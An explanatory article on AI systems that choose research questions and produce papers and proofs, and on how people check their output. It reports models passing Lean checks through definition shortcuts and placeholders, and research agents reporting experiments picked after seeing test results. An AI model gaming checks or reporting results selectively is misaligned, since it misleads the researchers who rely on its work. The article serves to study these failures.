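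In 2025 Sakana AI submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The organisers had agreed to the experiment, and the reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI system but not which ones. The workshop's theme, unexpected failures in deep learning, set the topic for the system. Sakana's researchers selected the three papers they considered best from those the system had generated.

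One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, averaging 6.33, high enough for acceptance. It reported that a method meant to help neural networks generalise had not worked. Sakana AI withdrew it after the review, as planned. The other two papers scored too low to be accepted. Sakana AI judged that none of the three would have met the standard of the main conference, which accepts a much smaller share of submissions.

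The passing score shows that the system could write a paper that three reviewers found acceptable for a workshop, but it is little evidence of how often the system could do so. One success in three attempts is statistically compatible with an underlying success rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%, and that range applies only to papers that people had already picked as the best. Although the system chose the hypothesis, Sakana's researchers chose the papers and a workshop that welcomed negative results.

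### In place of an evaluator

The five cases leave different choices to the machine:

| Case | What people fixed | What the system chose | Who selected the result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent swarms | An area, review rules and a budget | Problems and methods | Reviewing agents, then the researchers | 45 potential papers, partly reviewed |
| Riemann hypothesis | One conjecture | Which partial result to prove | The model, then mathematicians | A large gain on a known measure |
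| Enzyme search | An enzyme family and a database | Which systems looked interesting | Agents, then scientists in the laboratory | A system with no known function |
| Gemini and Maria | A kind of reagent and a one-pot method | The reaction and the first experiments | Chemists, guided by test results | 52 compounds |
| AI Scientist | The workshop's topic | Hypotheses and experiments | Sakana's researchers | One passing paper out of three |

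The instruction partly replaces an evaluator. "One-pot" is close to a scoring rule, since a chemist can tell at once whether a method meets it. "Interesting" is too vague for that, because a biologist who wanted new medicines might use the word differently from one who studies evolution. The named researcher's interests that Gusev and Bernal Neira use fall between the two, giving the agents a fairly specific standard of relevance that nobody has to turn into a formula.

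Where the instruction leaves room, the model's own sense of what matters fills it, and adding agents may not make that sense more varied. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study in which nine model judges made such similar errors that together they were worth about two independent votes. A standard formula for the value of n equally correlated votes is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where r is the correlation between any two of them. Nine votes are worth two if r is about 0.44. With the same correlation, 950 votes would be worth only 2.3. The agents in the enzyme search were dividing up the DNA rather than voting on the same sequences, so having many of them did let the search cover more ground. But all of them were versions of Claude, and if Claude tends to overlook some kind of system, most of the 950 would probably overlook it too.

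People disagree about importance too. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that expert reviewers of the same manuscript agree only weakly. That disagreement can be useful across a field, because a project that one laboratory considers dull may appeal to another. If many laboratories let the same model choose their questions, they could lose some of the variety in what they study, even if the model picked better questions than the average scientist. Researchers could measure the effect by giving several models and several human groups the same data and open instruction, then comparing how much their choices overlap.

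The data and the budget also shape the choice of question, often before the model starts choosing. The swarms worked on problems from papers they could access, Claude searched one database of DNA, and Maria could plan only reactions that its robots could run. Even a model that is very good at choosing questions may never consider the best one if the data or the budget rules it out.

### Choosing the field

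In all five cases, people chose the field and the machine chose a question within it. Gusev and Bernal Neira picked areas near their own work. Anthropic decided to study biology, hired a team and selected the enzyme family. Molecule.one had spent years building a laboratory for chemical reactions, so its system was bound to choose a question about them.

Choosing between fields is harder because their results have no common measure. A mathematician can compare two bounds on the same quantity, and a chemist can compare two yields, but nobody has a formula for weighing a new bound in optimization against a better catalyst. People decide based on what they guess will be useful, what they enjoy, what they know how to do and what someone will pay for. Some of these reasons, such as enjoyment, do not apply to a swarm of agents, and most of the others come from the people who pay for the computation.

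The swarm runs came closest to showing how a machine might choose between fields, since the same procedure produced work in six areas. But a separate swarm worked on each area, and people divided the computation among them. Gusev and Bernal Neira could give one swarm all six areas and a single allowance of computation. Its agents would then have to decide whether to spend another week on optimization or on catalysis, where the earlier swarm had screened more than 30 directions and ranked four laboratory programmes but could not run any experiments.

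## The final human check

However a search chooses its question, someone has to judge whether the result is correct, new and important, and whether to publish it, test it or build on it. A result can meet one of these criteria and fail another. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had only found existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, said that "open" there means only that he does not know a solution. The papers were worth finding because Bloom had missed them, but the solutions were not new.

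### Kakeya sets

Computers can do most of the checking for correctness in some areas of mathematics. Georgiev and colleagues used three AI systems in sequence to work on Kakeya sets, which are sets of points that contain a complete line in every direction. In a three-dimensional space where each coordinate takes five values, for example, the aim is to include a line in each of the 31 directions using as few of the 125 points as possible.

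AlphaEvolve wrote programs that built small Kakeya sets for many primes p, where p is the number of values each coordinate can take. Counting the points gives the exact size of the set for each prime tested, but does not prove what the size is for other primes. So the researchers asked Deep Think, a version of Gemini built for long reasoning, for a general formula and a proof. They then compared the formula with the sizes recorded for several primes.

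This comparison is quick and catches many mistakes. If the true size is a cubic polynomial in p, a wrong cubic can agree with it at no more than three primes, so testing four primes would expose the error. But the true size may not follow a single polynomial, and a correct formula can come with a faulty proof. For one construction in three dimensions, the researchers had AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, turn Deep Think's argument into a formal Lean proof. In four and five dimensions, people checked the proofs by hand.

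The new sets improved only the lower-order terms of the known sizes. Suppose the old size was p³/4 + p² and the new one is p³/4 + 7p²/8. The new set is then about 0.5% smaller when p is 101 and 0.05% smaller when p is 1,009. Lean can confirm that the second formula is correct, but a mathematician has to decide whether so small an improvement deserves a paper. It might if the construction contains an idea that would work elsewhere.

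### What a formal proof leaves open

Lean confirms that a formal statement follows from its definitions and assumptions, but a person still has to confirm that it is the statement the mathematician meant to prove. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a formal proof in kinetic theory, which describes large collections of moving particles. The theorem was about a class of functions, but the only function that met the definition was the one that is zero everywhere. Lean accepted the proof because the statement was true, and a human reviewer noticed that the theorem was trivial.

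Language models also exploit this gap. In one swarm from 2026, 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition. A separate audit rejected 19 of 44 proofs that had compiled, because they contained a placeholder that makes Lean assume the result. Lean can list every assumption a proof relies on, which exposes the placeholder but not a distorted definition. Models passed without proving the intended claim even though proof checkers are among the most reliable evaluators.

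Even so, people have much less to check than before, because the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof. A specialist may need to read two pages instead of 100.

A formal proof and a written one can also differ. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had proved that a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. The company released a 166-page paper and a Lean proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two do not match. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a different solution from the one in the paper, and OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. A mathematician who studies the paper is therefore reading an argument that no computer has checked.

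Most of the mathematicians' complaints about the paper concern how little they can learn from it. Those who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was technically correct. But Gómez-Serrano, one of AlphaEvolve's four mathematicians, said it "is not written for humans" and would need serious rewriting before it could help the field. Researchers had hoped a solution would give them new tools for understanding fluids, but the proof has not yet done so.

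### Searching for earlier work

A literature search can find earlier work, but finding none does not prove that a result is new. The earlier work may use different terms, sit behind a paywall or not be published yet. In the dispute over Anthropic's enzyme system, the earlier work that the Copenhagen group describes was unpublished.

Models can still shorten the search. *New Nikodym set constructions over finite fields* (2025) used Gemini Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, to locate some references, and then verified them. This works well because a person can open a suggested paper and see whether it contains the result. A person can't check the tool's answer this way when it suggests no papers.

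Gusev and Bernal Neira summarise several tests of automated novelty checks from 2026. In one, 18 models often gave the right verdict on whether a paper was new but much less often supported it with sound evidence and reasoning. In another, a tool built to screen mathematical results missed earlier work whenever the source was outside the collections it searched. All 18 models were older than those in the swarm runs, so newer models may do better, but they would still miss sources they can't access.

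Another project on Erdős problems most clearly shows the harm of weak screening. A partly automated search of 700 problems produced 212 candidate solutions, 200 of which were graded. Of those, 63 were correct but only 13 were meaningful, and most of the 13 were rediscoveries. Even with a perfect check of the proofs, about four out of five results that passed would have had little value.

### More results than reviewers

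The system that took about 6,500 candidate problems from 51,000 papers faced the same shortage of reviewers. Zeyu Zheng and colleagues describe it in *The Problem Is the Problem* (2026), which Gusev and Bernal Neira summarise. Automated grading reduced the output to 77 results. Experts reviewed 15 of them, and one result later turned out to be already known. The other 62 had passed only the automated grading.

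The experts could see only results that passed that grading. If it wrongly rejected a good result, no expert could correct the error, and reviewing more of the 77 would not have helped. The researchers could measure how often this happened by giving experts a random sample of the rejected results, but with so few reviews available, each rejected result they reviewed would leave a promising one unchecked.

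*Bolzano* (2026) describes a similar system with a more cautious approach to publication. Its agents extract open problems from recent papers, attempt each one and compare promising answers with the original question, including its exact assumptions. An automated audit then checks the answers for gaps and for overlap with known results, and suggests what people should review first. The researchers reported only four results for papers accepted at STOC 2026, a leading theoretical computer science conference. They had checked all four carefully, and the source papers' authors had verified them.

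The person who posed a problem is an excellent reviewer because they know what they meant and have probably followed later work. But they did not agree to review machine-written answers, and a popular open problem could attract dozens of them. If several laboratories ran such systems every month, the same few specialists would receive most of the review requests.

Other scientists report a milder form of this burden. Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Of those who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the time they saved checking its output.

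### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, far more than any group of reviewers could read quickly. The manuscripts cover 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and that an average result took the equivalent of three hours of computation in ChatGPT Pro.

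OpenAI had released only ten results in August, all with complete Lean proofs, according to Quartz (2026). In October, about 42% of the main results had such a proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If each family has one main result, about 156 had a formal proof and 216 did not.

It is less clear who reviewed the others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative said OpenAI released about half of the results without full verification. OpenAI also consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says the group confirmed the breakthroughs, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the group had not endorsed them. The second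 account better fits the group's role of advising on how to release the work.

The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. One contained a sign error, and the other two relied on the construction that the error had invalidated. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI's own audit or outside experts found the error. The company also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair a proof. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, but the true share with problems could be much higher, because these are only the ones noticed within a day.

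Specialists have since sampled the collection. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his area of number theory. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he considered seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but also expects some serious errors. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the writing AI slop. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems.

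As of late November, nobody appears to have published a count of the results that independent mathematicians had confirmed. For most results that have a Lean proof, that proof remains the strongest evidence, provided the formal statement matches the written claim. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first. Reviewers could then have started with a smaller set and concentrated on what the theorems meant.

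Reviewers can sometimes tell that a result would be important before anyone has established that it is correct. One manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University saying that a human who did this would receive "an instant Fields Medal". At the other extreme, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that some of the questions were so specific that several mathematicians suspected the model had generated them itself. If so, reviewers could spend weeks checking proofs that answer questions no person had asked.

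### How well reviewers find faults

People miss many errors even when they have time to look. In controlled trials that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, peer reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors that researchers had planted in a manuscript, and training helped little. If each of three reviewers independently had a 30% chance of noticing an error, all three would miss it about a third of the time. Errors in machine-written mathematics may be even harder to catch because, as the mathematician Lauren Williams told Nature, a model's proof can look convincing and its flaws can take a long time to find.

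Some faults cannot be seen in the finished paper. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined two systems that carry out machine-learning research and write it up: Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist. They invented a task in which a program must work out a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes, so that the task could not have been in the models' training data. They looked for four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, using test data during training, misusing measures of success and selecting results after seeing them.

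Both systems used test results to choose which experiments to report, though neither trained on the test data. They favoured experiments that did well on the test even when the training or validation results were weak. Suppose a system tries ten methods, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and tests each on a separate set of 1,000 examples. By chance, the best will score about 72% on average. A paper that reports only that method would look the same as an honest paper about a single method that scored 72%, even though the selected method's true accuracy is still 70%.

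Luo and colleagues then had a language model judge whether such faults were present. It was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. They recommend that journals and conferences require the logs and code. Human reviewers might do better or worse than the model, but they also cannot find a discarded experiment in a paper that never mentions it.

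Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had an AI agent's work reviewed by researchers who had already spent months on the same questions. These were the central research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate computing funds to answer each question. The papers' original authors then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

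The reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had completed all the engineering without help, but it had tested its ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. The reviewers knew a machine had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. However, their criticisms were specific, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar failures.

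The agent's own AI reviewers had identified many of the same problems and never recommended acceptance over dozens of rounds of revision. The agent usually responded by adding caveats to its existing findings and continuing with the same approach. It finished with more than half of its model budget unspent. Better automated criticism would not have saved these projects, because the agent did not change direction in response to the criticism it had. A human supervisor could have stopped the work on the first day.

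Newer systems may not fail in the same way. Gusev and Bernal Neira point to Google's ScientistTwo, which also uses Opus 4.8 for coding and experiments. Nine human reviewers rated 33 of its papers about as highly as accepted conference papers. However, the system's builders reported these ratings, and ScientistTwo's tasks had datasets and programs that could score the results, which the open-ended projects lacked. On Terminal-Bench Science, a set of scientific computing tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 10%, while OpenAI reports that its newer GPT-6 Astra scored 65%.

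### Deciding what to test in a laboratory

In mathematics, reviewers can usually check a result before anyone relies on it. Laboratory scientists have to act on a hypothesis before they know whether it is correct, because they find out by running an experiment. The oncologists who chose from Co-Scientist's list of leukaemia drugs had to spend money based on their own judgement.

FutureHouse's Robin repeats this step several times. It proposes possible treatments, people run the experiments, and Robin analyses the results and suggests what to try next. In its best-known project, Robin looked for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It suggested helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris and identified ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, as a candidate. The evidence came from cells in a laboratory, so the drug would need clinical trials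 before doctors could use it for this disease.

People who run the experiments also help interpret the results. When a test fails, somebody has to decide whether the hypothesis was wrong, the cells were unhealthy or the dose was too low. If Robin receives only the final measurements, it relies on the experimenters' decision, just as Maria's second round of chemistry depended on the chemists' diagnosis of the first.

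Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden had a system that generated 1,933 hypotheses about yeast, and they chose to pursue only those about five amino acids. Restricting an experiment to a few chemicals makes it easier to prepare and compare, but the choice also excluded every other hypothesis, however good it was.

If researchers choose which hypotheses to test by topic, without considering how likely each is to be right, the success rate gives some indication of how good the system's usual output on that topic is. The success rate of Co-Scientist's leukaemia drugs is a less direct measure of the system because it also depended on how well the oncologists picked the most promising candidates.

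### Tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, anticipated this division of work in 2012, when he proposed that developers build advanced AI as a tool rather than an agent. Both would calculate which action best served a goal. An agent would then carry out that action, while a tool would show a person the action, its likely effects and some alternatives, and let them choose. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which suggests a route but does not drive the car.

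Eliezer Yudkowsky, who researched the risks of advanced AI at the Singularity Institute, replied that people may be unable to judge the options. A driver knows what a good route looks like, but a system much better than people at planning might recommend something whose consequences people cannot foresee. Their approval would then provide little protection.

FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and Co-Scientist are mostly tools in Karnofsky's sense, and several cases support his view. Ellenberg's group could read AlphaEvolve's program and find the hypercubes in it. Pertl and Overholt noticed that Co-Scientist had misunderstood their question about cancer. The researchers who reviewed the agent's machine-learning papers easily saw that they were poor. In each case, though, experts were checking output that was either short or plainly flawed, which is easier than judging work beyond one's own ability.

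The Navier–Stokes proof and the manuscripts that specialists could not understand are closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind. Mathematicians believe the proof is correct but have learned little from reading it. People also choose only from what the system shows them. Co-Scientist had rejected all but one of its 108 cancer strategies before Pertl saw the result, which left Pertl with a much smaller decision than choosing among them all.

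The disagreement depends largely on whether checking a result stays easier than producing it. Lean lets people accept a proof they cannot follow, as long as they understand the statement being proved. Similarly, an experiment can show whether a drug kills cancer cells, whatever reasoning led to the drug. Yudkowsky's objection is strongest for plans that nobody can easily test before carrying them out. Such a plan could do far more damage than a false theorem or a failed cell experiment.

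People can also refuse to act on a result until they understand it. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, the framework behind much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical foundation. According to Hindustan Times, the proof is 1,147 pages long, and the five physicists deciding what to do with it say they want to be convinced it is correct before they release it. Until they release it, other mathematicians cannot help check it.
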